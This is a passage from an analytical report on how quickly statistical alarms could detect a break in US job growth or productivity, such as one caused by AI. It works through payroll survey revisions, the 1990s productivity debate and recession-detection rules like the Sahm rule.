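An error of this size can completely hide a break. If growth falls by 50,000 just as the survey begins to overstate it by 75,000, published growth rises by 25,000. An alarm set for a 50,000 fall would then sound about once in 90 years, which is less often than if nothing had changed. True growth would have to fall by 125,000 for published growth to fall by 50,000.

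A constant overstatement does not affect the difference between the old average and the new figures if it was also there before the break, because both are too high by the same amount. The difference can be wrong if the error changes, or if the analyst compares uncorrected first releases with an old average taken from benchmarked data.

More months of the same data would not reveal the overstatement, so the analyst has to wait for another source. Averaging reduces random noise, but the average of twelve figures that are each 75,000 too high is also 75,000 too high. If a break and an overstatement had both begun in April 2024, the analyst would have learned of the error from the preliminary benchmark in September 2025, after 17 months, and BLS would have corrected the official series in February 2026, after 22 months.

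### If the first release is too low

An error in the other direction causes a false alarm. If actual growth has not changed but first releases begin to understate it by 75,000 a month, the alarm set for a 50,000 fall sounds after six or seven months on average, instead of 120. An analyst who has only the first releases cannot distinguish this from a real break.

First releases can understate job growth by much more. From August to December 2021, they averaged 274,000 new jobs a month, while the third estimates averaged 549,000. November's figure rose from 210,000 to 647,000. A sudden understatement of 275,000 a month would set off the alarm in the example within about two months.

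Published job growth can also appear to break when the survey stops overstating it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary benchmark for March 2026 implies that the survey overstated growth by less than 7,000 a month over the preceding year, nearly 70,000 a month less than the year before. If true growth had stayed the same, published growth would have dropped by that difference because the survey had become more accurate. An alarm calibrated on the earlier first releases would have sounded after seven or eight months.

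That result complicates the search for effects of AI in 2026, because BLS improved its birth-death method in the same period. An analyst who compares new first releases with old ones may mistake the improvement for a slowdown. Recalculating the old average after each benchmark removes most of this problem, but the analyst has to wait for the benchmark.

### Waiting for the tax records

The tax-record count has almost no sampling error, so a break is easier to see in it. If its only noise is real monthly swings with a standard deviation of 40,000, a fall of 50,000 gives *d* = 1.25, and the alarm needs 4.6 months of data. Publication takes another six months, so the total delay is 10.6 months, slightly less than the 11.1 months for the payroll survey.

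This comparison understates the noise in the payroll survey. If true job growth swings by 40,000 from month to month, the survey picks up those swings on top of its sampling error of 75,000, which brings its total noise to 85,000. The next table corrects for this.

| Fall in monthly job growth | Payroll survey, *S* = 85,000 | Tax records, *S* = 40,000, plus six months |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 29 months | 18 months |
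| 50,000 | 13 months | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 8 months |

A break would show up sooner in the payroll survey than in the tax records only if it were large. A small break would take years to detect in the noisy survey figures, so the tax records' extra precision would save more time than their six-month publication lag adds. If the survey's first releases showed only half of a 50,000 fall while the tax records showed all of it, the break would be detectable in the tax records more than a year sooner.

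The comparison depends on the figure of 40,000 for real swings in job growth, which is a guess. With real swings of 60,000, a 50,000 fall takes about 15 months to show in the payroll survey and 14 in the tax records. With swings of 80,000, closer to what the 2026 figures suggest, both take about 18 months. The tax records, though slower to be published, show the fall about as soon as the survey over a fairly wide range of assumptions, but they show it clearly sooner only if true job growth is much steadier than the published figures.

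Quarterly publication adds to the wait. The Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled the count for the fourth quarter of 2025 for 2 June 2026, when December's figure would be five months old, November's six and October's seven. The calculation uses the average, six months. A 50,000 fall takes 9.6 months to detect in the tax records if the running total crosses the threshold in the last month of a quarter, and 11.6 months if it crosses in the first. Publishing each month's count separately, five months after the month ended, would shorten the wait by one month on average.

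BLS publishes the tax-record count without seasonal adjustment, and the seasonal swings are many times larger than any break considered here. An analyst has to either adjust the figures, which can remove part of a new break, or compare them with a year earlier, which is slow to show one. Detection would therefore probably take longer than 10.6 months. BLS also revises the count, so even an alarm based on it may need correcting.

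### What the calculation leaves out

The equations treat each month's noise as independent. A correlation of 0.2 between neighboring months has about the same effect as raising *S* from 75,000 to 92,000, so the delay in detecting a 50,000 fall rises from 11 months to about 14.

Sampling error, by contrast, seems to shorten the delay slightly. Bureau of Labor Statistics slides give a 90 percent interval of plus or minus 116,000 for a one-month change in employment and 340,000 for a twelve-month change. If monthly errors were independent, the twelve-month interval would be about 402,000, so some errors evidently cancel over a year. By itself, this would cut the delay for a 50,000 fall to about nine months. Which effect is larger depends on how persistent the real swings are. The intervals cover only sampling error, so they also leave out a benchmark error that pushes every month's estimate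 in the same direction.

A gradual break takes longer to detect. If payroll growth fell by 50,000 in twelve equal monthly steps, the alarm would sound roughly 20 months after the first step. A gradual break is probably more realistic for AI, since employers adopt new tools at different times and many would reduce hiring before they cut existing jobs. A decline spread over five years would take even longer to detect, and it might have no single starting date by the time the alarm sounded.

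If the starting average is unknown, errors in estimating it can make a break show up sooner or later. An average estimated from 24 months of data, with monthly noise of 75,000, has a standard error of about 15,000. The table shows how an error of that size affects the alarm for a 50,000 fall.

| Estimate of the old average | Average time until a false alarm | Delay after a 50,000 fall |
|---|---|---|
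| 15,000 too low | 419 months | 18 months |
| Correct | 120 months | 11 months |
| 15,000 too high | 44 months | 8 months |

An estimate that is too high makes detection faster, but only by making false alarms nearly three times as frequent. If the analyst raises the threshold to allow for uncertainty in the estimate, detection takes longer.

The choice of base period can matter far more than an error of 15,000. An analyst who took 2019 as normal, with about 165,000 new jobs a month, would have found a break long ago, while one who took 2025 as normal, with 15,000 a month, would be looking for a fall from a level already close to zero. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026, so normal growth may also still be falling for reasons unrelated to AI.

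## The 1990s productivity acceleration as a test case

The US productivity acceleration of the 1990s offers a check on these calculated delays. It is the closest precedent for an AI-driven break, because a new technology lastingly changed an economic trend and economists had to recognise the change from figures that statistical agencies later revised. Computers, along with their software and networks, raised the growth rate of *labor productivity*, or output per hour of work.

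Looking back from 2006, Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* puts average productivity growth at close to 3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1995 and about 3 percent after that. Even a doubling of trend growth could easily be missed because quarterly growth was so volatile. Expressed as an annual rate, it had a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, and in 43 percent of quarters it was either negative or above 5 percent.

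### How opinion moved

In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder put trend productivity growth at 1.1 percent, the average of the previous 23 years. Kevin Stiroh, using data up to the third quarter of 1998, wrote that it was "still too early to tell" whether the long slowdown had ended. Blinder and Janet Yellen later recalled that even in 1998, in standard tests, the faster growth still appeared to be cyclical. By 2000 Robert Gordon, a prominent sceptic, accepted that productivity had revived, but he attributed much of the revival to the boom and to computer manufacturing. In 2002 Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh described a consensus that the revival would last. Gordon withdrew his objection a year later, after very strong growth in 2002 and 2003. Most of these statements come from van Norden's review of the debate.

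Published forecasts moved in much the same way. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) compares them with the data that forecasters had at the time. Each column below gives the figures available early in that year, in percent.

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth in 1995 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
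| Productivity growth in 1996 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Productivity growth in 1997 | | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Productivity growth in 1998 | | | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Productivity growth in 1999 | | | | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Trend estimate, Congressional Budget Office | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Trend estimate, professional forecasters | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Professional forecasters put productivity growth at 1.6 percent in 1995, then lowered their estimate just as the acceleration was getting under way. They raised it by 0.7 percentage points between early 1999 and early 2000.

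Recognition took roughly three to six years, depending on when the acceleration began, which economists dispute. Blinder and Yellen chose the end of 1995. Bruce Hansen's 2001 tests on monthly manufacturing data gave dates from 1994 to 1997 for different series, and Kahn and Rich settled on 1997. Ray Fair still disputed the acceleration itself in 2004. He argued that late 1995 was simply a low point in the business cycle and that productivity growth, adjusted for the cycle, had barely improved by 1999.

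Economists were no quicker to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970. It lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, six years after the slowdown began.

### What the revisions contributed

In January 1997 the official figures showed two consecutive years of weak productivity growth and no sign of an acceleration. Two years later, revisions had raised the figure for 1996 from 0.7 to 2.5 percent. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had suspected as early as December 1995 that the official figures were missing something. *Lessons From the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2010) quotes him telling colleagues that "the data are lousy". The revisions supported his suspicion for 1996 but not for 1995, since the 2004 figures still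 put growth that year at only 0.6 percent.

Another large revision came in late 1999, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis overhauled the national accounts. Among other changes, it began to count as output the software that businesses write for their own use, as Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* The new methods added 0.4 percentage points a year to measured economic growth for 1987–1994 and 0.2 points for 1995–1998. By themselves, they raised estimates of the trend but made the acceleration look smaller.

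Edge and colleagues measured the effect of revisions with a simple updating rule, a Kalman filter with its gain fixed at 0.115. They applied the rule to the data available each January, and then to the data as they stood in 2004.

| Trend estimate (percent) | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the vintage of that year | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
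| From the data as revised by 2004 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The rule follows the professional forecasters closely on the original vintages, including their dip in 1997 and jump in 2000. The rule's 2000 jump is 0.5 points on those vintages but 0.1 points on the revised data, so most of it came from revisions.

Edge and colleagues conclude that economists did not raise their estimates sooner because the figures up to 1998 showed no acceleration. That explains the dip but probably not the whole delay, because even on fully revised data the rule's estimate rises only from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 1.8 percent in 1999. Better data would have raised forecasters' estimates of the trend but given them hardly any earlier evidence that it had changed.

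The rule is slow because it moves only 11.5 percent of the way towards each new figure. It takes almost six years to absorb half of a lasting shift. A gain of 0.219 instead of 0.115, which Edge and colleagues also tried, shortens this to about three years, but the estimates then swing much more than the published forecasts did. The right gain is very uncertain. In one study that Edge and colleagues cite, the 90 percent confidence interval included zero, which would mean never updating.

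### Adding wages and consumption

Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, tried to detect the change sooner by adding data on pay and consumer spending. In the standard theory of economic growth, workers' pay and consumer spending each remain a constant share of output in the long run, so output, pay and spending per hour worked should follow a common trend set by technology. A lasting acceleration raises all three, whereas an error in measured output need not affect pay.

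Their model splits each series into three parts:

*Q*ᵢₜ = γᵢ*X*ₜ + λᵢ*x*ₜ + *z*ᵢₜ

Here *X* is the common trend, *x* is the business cycle and *z* is the component specific to series *i*. The weight γ is the same for output, pay and consumption. Kahn and Rich also include hours worked, with γ set to zero, to help identify the cycle. The trend's growth rate switches between a high and a low regime, which they estimated in 2006 at 2.9 and 1.3 percent a year.

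With only productivity and hours, the probability of high growth was still about 50 percent in mid-2002, after more than six years of faster growth. Adding pay and consumption raised it to 97 percent. Kahn and Rich later tried adding stock prices, since markets react quickly, but found them too volatile to help.

Kahn and Rich cut the data off at earlier dates to see how soon the model would have detected the acceleration. With data up to the end of 1998, the probability of high growth was 69 percent, and one more quarter of data raised it above 90 percent. The 69 percent reading would have been little use at the time, because the model had already produced similar readings by mistake. The probability had reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992, and later data reduced each of these to 10 percent or less.

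That test used revised data. In 2006 Kahn and Rich repeated it on the August vintage of each year from 1993 onwards, except 1996, when a change in index method meant there was no consistent series. The probability of high growth rose distinctly in the 1998 vintage, and by 1999 it was almost the same as in hindsight. They conclude that the model would have given a preliminary sign within a year of the change and a conclusive one within two.

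This claim depends on dating the change to 1997. If the acceleration began at the end of 1995, the conclusive signal took more than three and a half years to appear. Whichever date is right, the signal came only about six months before forecasters raised their estimates.

Kahn and Rich also designed the model after the acceleration, with two growth rates that match past US experience. Jacobs and van Norden object that it allows only these two rates and makes every series change at once. Van Norden adds that it treats any change after the 1970s and 1980s as a return to the pattern of the 1960s. These are poor assumptions for AI, which could raise productivity growth to an unprecedented rate, or change employment without a matching change in pay.

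The model did less well after 2005. Kahn and Rich had included pay to help separate the productivity trend from noise, but weak pay growth that year caused a false alarm when it began to raise the probability that productivity had returned to its low-growth state. After BLS revised pay growth upwards, the probability dropped below 5 percent, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported trend productivity growth of nearly 3 percent.

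Later data did not support the reassurance either. Productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Van Norden disputes the claim of quick detection mainly by pointing to early 2006, when the model's probability of low growth rose from under 10 percent to over 95 percent and then fell back below 60 percent. Anyone who treated 95 percent as conclusive would have announced a break and then had to retract it.

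### Testing every Canadian vintage

In his own study, Van Norden examined what a formal test would have found at each date if nobody had chosen the model with hindsight. He used figures for Canadian output per employee as they were published each quarter from 1976 to 2009. Revisions to this series are large. First estimates of four-quarter growth averaged 0.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the revisions to them had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

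He used Andrews's end-of-sample test to look for breaks in the latest data of every vintage from early 1990 to mid-2009. For each vintage he tried every break date in the last 15 percent of the sample. Most of the significant results came from vintages published around recessions, in 1991, 2001 and late 2008, and they tended to disappear as new data arrived.

Some of the strongest evidence was for a break in the first half of 1999. It persisted from one vintage to the next until May 2002, when Statistics Canada published a benchmark revision of GDP and all the evidence disappeared. An analyst who had waited for several successive vintages to confirm the break would still have been wrong according to the later data.

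Van Norden then repeated the exercise using only the 2009 vintage, cut off at each earlier date, so the difference between the two sets of results is due entirely to revisions. In 2001 and late 2006, the original figures gave significant evidence of breaks that the revised figures did not support. The opposite happened more often, especially in the 1990s, when revisions produced strong evidence of breaks that the original figures had not shown. These changes mostly concerned events several years in the past, so waiting a quarter or two for better numbers would not have helped much.

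Van Norden ran hundreds of tests, so some of the results were bound to be flukes. Only two episodes were significant in a version of the test that allows for the search over dates. In early 2001 this test indicated a break in 1997, and in late 2008 it indicated a break in 2008. He reads the 1997 break as a slowdown in Canada, at about the time US growth was speeding up.

He also simulated how often the test would catch a real change in a series that normally grows by 1.4 percent a year.

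| New growth rate | How often the test detects the change |
|---|---|
| 2.1 percent | 40 to 50 percent of the time within five years |
| 2.8 percent | Half the time after about six quarters, 90 percent after five years |
| 4.2 percent | More than half the time within a year |

The first row shows a range because the study gives "about half" in the main text and roughly 40 percent in the appendix. The US acceleration, at 1 to 1.5 points, falls near the middle row, so a good test could reasonably have taken about two years to detect it. But the simulations make detection easier, because they contain no revisions and the test always looks at the correct break date. US productivity growth was also more volatile than the Canadian series, which makes a change of the same size harder to detect.

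### Revisions against hindsight

The Canadian results do not separate the effect of revisions to past figures from the effect of data for later years, which may show that an apparent change was temporary. Goto and colleagues separated the two in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, using 408 vintages of US output per hour. Their model treats each year's growth as a slowly drifting trend plus a business cycle, and combines five releases for each year, from the first to the last available.

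The model gives the benchmark and later revisions 54 percent of the total weight it places on a year's data. If the first release for a year is one point higher than expected, the estimate of the next year's trend rises by about 0.15 points. If a benchmark revision later adds one point, the estimate rises by 0.35 points. These benchmarks, which accompany changes of base year, came as much as 14 years apart.

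Even so, revisions are not the main source of uncertainty. The table shows how the uncertainty about the trend in a single year changes over time. It is measured as a variance and given as a percentage of its value before any figures for that year exist.

| Information used | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Earlier years only, with the model's parameters known | 97% |
| First release for the year added | 81% |
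| All revisions to that year added | 67% |
| Twelve later years of data added | 26% |

Revising the year's figure removes 14 percentage points of the uncertainty, while adding data from later years removes 41. For multifactor productivity, which measures output relative to both labor and capital, the reductions are 9 and 42 points. The comparison slightly understates the contribution of revisions because it uses fully revised data for the twelve later years, but correcting for that probably wouldn't change which contribution is larger.

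Official estimates of multifactor productivity growth in 2010 stayed around 3 percent through every revision, but the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of that year's underlying trend fell from 1.2 to 0.6 percent and then jumped to 3.0 percent in March 2021. The office had changed its view of how far the economy was from normal in 2010.

When Goto and colleagues simulated using their model in real time, its trend estimates showed turning points a few years late and sometimes showed false changes around recessions. After five years the estimates changed little. The model's delays are therefore similar to those of forecasters in the 1990s, even though it makes statistically efficient use of every data release.

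### Why jobs are easier to measure than productivity

*Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2016) gives two reasons that first estimates of productivity growth are unusually unreliable. Output and employment usually rise and fall together, so productivity growth, the difference between their growth rates, varies less than either one. Revisions to output and employment are less closely related, so the errors cancel less.

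Suppose output grows by 3 percent and employment by 2 percent, so productivity grows by about 1 percent. If statisticians later add half a percentage point to output growth, the revision raises output growth by a sixth but productivity growth by about half.

Jacobs and van Norden (2010) calculated the size of the effect for annual growth in US output per worker by dividing the average squared revision to each series by the variance of its growth.

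| Annual growth in | Squared revisions relative to variance of growth |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.19 |
| Employment | 0.09 |
| Output per worker | 0.94 |

Revisions to productivity growth were almost as large as the variation in productivity growth itself, with a ratio of 0.94. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.85 between output growth and employment growth, but a slightly negative correlation between their revisions. If the revisions had been as closely correlated as the growth rates, the ratio would have been about 0.27.

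More recent labor data were also revised less than productivity data. For 2000 to 2015, Glaser and colleagues compared the preliminary estimate for each quarter with the estimate five years later. Estimates of annualized growth changed by an average of 1.6 percentage points for productivity and 0.7 points for hours worked. Revisions to hours became small after about two years, and revisions to productivity after about five.

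An analyst watching job counts therefore has an advantage over one watching productivity in the 1990s, but the ratio of 0.09 overstates it because much of the variation in employment growth comes from recessions, which are far larger than a moderate break. By a rough calculation from Jacobs and van Norden's figures, a typical revision to a year's employment growth was a little under 0.4 percentage points. A fall of 50,000 jobs a month, on a base of about 160 million, lowers yearly growth by about the same amount. First figures are good enough to show a recession, but later revisions to them can be as large as a moderate break.

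Monthly job counts also provide evidence faster than productivity data. Edge and colleagues estimate that the productivity shifts of the 1970s and 1990s were about as large as one standard deviation of annual growth. In the measure behind Lorden's bound, a shift of that size provides 0.5 units of evidence a year. A fall of 50,000 jobs a month against noise of 75,000 provides about 2.7 units a year, or about five times as much. A calculated delay of 11 months for payrolls is therefore compatible with a delay of several years for productivity. The advantage shrinks if the noise is not independent from month to month, as in a recession.

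The need for hindsight carries over most directly to the labor market. Even with perfect job counts, an analyst in the first year of weak growth could not tell a lasting break from a temporary slowdown. In the productivity studies, data from later years settled that question more often than better figures for the original year did.

### US productivity in 2026

Productivity is growing quickly again. On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. A month earlier it had estimated 3.6 percent. BLS raised its estimate of output growth by 1.2 percentage points and lowered its estimate of hours growth by 0.1 points. It also raised its estimate of productivity growth over the past four quarters to 2.4 percent, from the 2.1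 percent reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

The new figure is still based on the 6 November job counts, so it does not include December's downward revision to the September job gain. That revision alone would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the annual rate.

Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Van Norden's test detected increases close in size to the 0.8-percentage-point rise over the previous cycle only about half the time within five years. Nearly three of the years since 2019 came before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can hardly account for the whole increase. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not attribute the increase to any cause, and Goto and colleagues' productivity data end in early 2023, too soon to test for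 an effect of generative AI. It is still unclear whether AI has changed the trend.

Kahn and Rich's method would be harder to apply now than in the 1990s. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent over the past four quarters, far less than productivity. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In a model where pay follows productivity, the weak pay growth would count as evidence against an acceleration, even if the acceleration were real and most of the gains were going to the owners of capital.

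## What recession alarms achieve with labor data

The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a trigger for stimulus payments, is a simple alarm based on unemployment. It would have detected every US recession since 1960 within seven months, whereas economists took years to recognise the productivity acceleration of the 1990s.

The rule averages the unemployment rate *u* over the latest three months and measures how far that average is above its lowest level in the past year:

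*ū*ₜ = (*u*ₜ + *u*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ₋₂) / 3

*U*ₜ = *ū*ₜ − lowest *ū* from month *t* − 12 to month *t*

The rule signals a recession when *U* reaches 0.5 percentage points. In this made-up example, unemployment starts to rise in month 2 after holding steady at 3.6 percent for more than a year.

| Month | Unemployment rate (%) | Three-month average (%) | *U* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.60 | 0 |
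| 2 | 3.8 | 3.67 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.77 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.93 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.07 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.20 | 0.60 (signal) |

In month 4, the unemployment rate is already half a point above its low, so averaging delays the signal by two months. But averaging also keeps a single bad month from triggering the rule unless unemployment jumps by 1.5 points.

The rule suits real-time use because BLS hardly revises the unemployment rate, so an analyst will seldom have to withdraw a signal. Very small differences can still matter near the threshold. Michaillat and Saez (2024) calculated in *Has the Recession Started?* that *U* was 0.53 points in July 2024 using the published rates, which BLS rounds to one decimal place, but 0.49 using unrounded rates. The rule therefore signalled in July with the rounded rates, but would have signalled in August with the unrounded ones.

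### Adding job vacancies

Employers advertise fewer jobs in a recession, so Michaillat and Saez add a matching indicator for the vacancy rate, which is job openings as a share of the labor force. Their *V* is the fall in the three-month average of vacancies from its highest level in the past year. The combined indicator is the smaller of the two:

*x*ₜ = min(*U*ₜ, *V*ₜ)

Under this rule, a recession may have begun when *x* reaches 0.3 points and has certainly begun when it reaches 0.8. Between those thresholds, the probability that one has begun is (*x* − 0.3) / 0.5.

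Waiting for both series to worsen allows a lower threshold, so it need not be slower. Sahm's threshold cannot be lower because *U* reached 0.5 in June 2003 without a recession. Vacancies also gave a misleading reading in July 1967. Because the two series tend to give misleading readings at different times, taking the smaller value removes most of these errors.

In *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, Michaillat (2025) reports that the combined rule detects a recession an average of 1.2 months after it begins, compared with 2.7 months for the Sahm rule. The longest delay is three months for the combined rule and seven for the Sahm rule. These figures probably cover the nine recessions since 1960, because the Sahm rule works poorly before then. Over all 15 recessions since 1929, the combined rule's average delay is 1.9 months. The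 2024 paper gave shorter average delays, 0.8 months for the combined rule and 2.1 for the Sahm rule, but it sometimes dated a signal to the month before it occurred.

The combined rule is not always faster than the Sahm rule. In 2008 it signalled in April, two months after the Sahm rule, because vacancies were slow to fall.

All these delays run from the official start of the recession to the month whose data trigger the signal, so they exclude the wait for publication. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the official start dates. The committee waits until it is confident that it will not have to revise a date, and since 1978 it has announced recessions an average of 6.3 months after they began.

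### Searching for a better rule

The three-month average and the one-year window are somewhat arbitrary, so Michaillat had a computer try many alternatives. It smoothed unemployment and vacancies in different ways, compared them with their recent lows and highs over windows of different lengths, measured the changes in points or percentages, and combined the two series with different weights. In the 2025 version of the paper, the computer tried 10,000 thresholds on each of 69,212 indicators.

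Michaillat kept only rules that detected all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2021 and gave no false alarms. More than 2.3 million rules passed. But the test evidently counted signals without checking their dates, since one rule that passed gave its signals an average of 273 months, or almost 23 years, before the recessions.

To choose among the remaining rules, Michaillat calculated the mean and standard deviation of each rule's delays. Rules that signal earlier tend to be less consistent. For 210 of the rules, no other rule was both earlier and more consistent. He kept the seven of these whose delays had a standard deviation below three months. On average, the seven signalled 2.2 months after a recession began.

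He then turned the signals into a probability. If a rule with average delay μ and standard deviation σ signals in month *d*, the probability that a recession has begun by month *t* is

*P* = Φ((*t* − *d* + μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an average delay of 2.2 months and a standard deviation of 1.9, the probability is 88 percent in the month of the signal and 95 percent a month later. Michaillat averages the result over the seven rules.

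Using data for May 2025, this method gave a 71 percent probability that the United States was in recession. The formula treats every signal as correct and allows for uncertainty only about when the recession began. Five of the seven rules, or 71 percent, had signalled in the previous two years. The result therefore shows how many of the rules agreed, but gives little information about how often such signals are right.

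The NBER has not declared a recession for 2024 or 2025. In October 2026 Michaillat rewrote the paper and classed the labor market slowdown of 2023–2024 as a false alarm. The new version also requires signals to come at the right time, and only 1,028 of 95,832 indicators pass. In its simulation of what the algorithm would have shown, the recession probability for May 2025 is zero, down from 71 percent in the earlier version. Both versions use the same two data series, so most of the drop comes from the change of method.

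### How the backtests held up

The 2025 version did include *backtests*, in which Michaillat chose rules using only data up to a past date and tried them on later recessions. Rules chosen on data up to 1964, 1984 or 2004 detected every later recession up to 2021 without a false alarm, with average delays of 3.9, 1.2 and 2.7 months. Despite these records, the rules disagreed widely about May 2025, giving recession probabilities of 25, 83 and 58 percent.

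The 2026 version simulates the whole procedure from 1978 onwards, including the choice of method. It detects all six recessions since then. On average, the first warning comes after 1.2 months and the recession probability reaches 100 percent after 4.8 months. A rule chosen with knowledge of all six recessions takes 2.8 months to reach 100 percent, so hindsight makes the alarm look two months faster than it would have been.

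Even the simulated lead over the NBER is somewhat overstated. In 2020 the recession probability reached 100 percent in May, which Michaillat counts as one month before the NBER's announcement. But BLS published the May figures in early June, and the NBER made its announcement on 8 June, so the actual lead was a few days.

These tests also ignore revisions, because they use today's data.

### The false alarm of 2024

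By July 2024, many recession indicators had already signalled recessions that did not happen. Axios' *America's recession indicators are more busted than ever* (2024) suggested that the pandemic's unusual disruptions were to blame. The Sahm rule then signalled a recession too. The combined rule had crossed its lower threshold between March and April, and in August it gave a 48 percent probability of recession. In Michaillat's simulation, the probability reached 100 percent in July.

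Vacancies are included to filter out misleading rises in unemployment, but they didn't prevent this mistake because they had been falling since 2022 from an exceptional peak after the pandemic, so *V* was already high. In August 2024 the combined indicator equaled *U*, at 0.54 points, so the combined rule amounted to the Sahm rule with a lower threshold.

Michaillat considers the mistake understandable because industrial production also shrank for part of this period. He adds that the labor market was unusually hot before it cooled, with vacancies falling from two per unemployed person to one, and that unemployment never rose above what he considers full employment. Christina and David Romer, two members of the NBER's dating committee, proposed in 2020 that the bureau define recessions by how far the economy falls short of normal. By that definition, 2024 would not count as a recession.

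The recession rules correctly detected that the labor market had weakened, but they misidentified the cause because a recession is the only cause they are designed to signal. An AI alarm built the same way could wrongly attribute a weakening to AI.

### Too many rules and too few recessions

If enough rules are tested, some will fit the past by luck. The 2025 search covered about 692 million combinations of indicator and threshold. If each combination had only a random 50% chance of being right about each of the 15 recessions, about 21,000 would have had a perfect record.

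Michaillat replies that all the rules use only two independent data series, which limits how much they can fit by luck. As a placebo test, he also checked whether the same rules could detect the deaths of US first ladies, of which there were also 15 between 1929 and 2021. The rules failed, and the standard deviation of their errors was more than 40 years.

The placebo test is convincing evidence that the rules respond to something real in the economy. It is much weaker evidence that they can distinguish a recession from a slowdown. That task is harder, and in the 2024 slowdown about a third of the 1,521 rules that had been perfect until then failed it, including the one the simulation had selected at every stage since 1995.

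In the 2026 version, Michaillat used seven simulated tests to compare 34 methods for choosing a recession rule. The seven methods that simply picked the rules with the earliest past signals came last. He notes that designers of recession rules usually choose them this way.

A perfect record over 15 recessions would be limited evidence even for a rule chosen in advance. A rule that misses 18 percent of recessions still has a 5 percent chance of catching 15 in a row.

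### First-release GDP and other countries

*Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* applies Michaillat's 2025 method to the first published figures for gross domestic product. The selected rules detected all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021, an average of 3.04 months after they began. They gave a recession probability of essentially zero throughout 2022–2025, avoiding the false alarm of 2024.

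But the record is fragile, since a rule chosen on data up to 2004 gave four false alarms in the following two decades. GDP is also quarterly, and the first estimate comes about a month after the quarter ends, so if a recession begins at the start of a quarter, nearly four months can pass before there is any GDP figure for it.

Japan is a harder test for labor data because its unemployment rate moves so little. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*, found that the Sahm rule with its US threshold detected only 4 of 11 recessions since 1970. They then searched 95,832 indicators for rules that fitted Japan and reported an average delay of 0.06 months. Individual signals came as much as nine months early or five months late, but early and late signals offset each other in the average.

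Their backtests show how much the result depends on having seen the recessions already.

| Rules chosen on data up to | Recessions in those data | Average delay afterwards | False alarms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 0.7 months | 0 |
| 2004 | 8 | 3.9 months early | 1 |
| 1994 | 6 | 23.1 months | 2 |

When trained on six recessions, the method was hardly faster than Japan's official dating, which takes 26.5 months on average. Leaving out the weak 2012 recession lengthened the average delay on the full data from almost zero to about two months. Sikand and Zhang argue that the 2012 episode helps the method detect the gradual downturns typical of Japan. Their explanation is plausible, but a method this sensitive to one ambiguous case would be hard to rely on.

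The OECD published a broader test in March 2026, covering 32 countries. It gave each country its own threshold for the Sahm rule, chosen to balance false alarms against missed recessions, and counted only the first signal after at least six months without one. Of the 154 signals, 37 percent were false, and the rule missed 31 percent of recessions. The test was lenient because it counted a signal as correct if a recession occurred within a year before or after it, and because it set the thresholds using the same data it tested them on. The rule missed no recessions in ten countries, so it can work well outside the United States, but its US record is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere.

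### Are vacancies as reliable as unemployment?

Michaillat describes revisions to the unemployment and vacancy data as generally minimal. He relies on New York Fed economists Richard Crump, Domenico Giannone and David Lucca, who wrote in 2020 that the first data were "almost indistinguishable" from the final version. But they were recommending rules based on unemployment, so their judgement may not extend to vacancies.

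According to Michaillat, BLS publishes a preliminary count of job openings each month and updates it a month later, when more replies have arrived. It also revises five years of data every January. With a labor force of about 170 million, the combined rule's threshold of 0.3 percentage points equals about 510,000 openings. Revising one month's count by 300,000 would change the three-month average by 100,000, or 0.06 percentage points. An error of that size would matter only near the threshold, but several in the same direction could make a signal come a month or more earlier or later.

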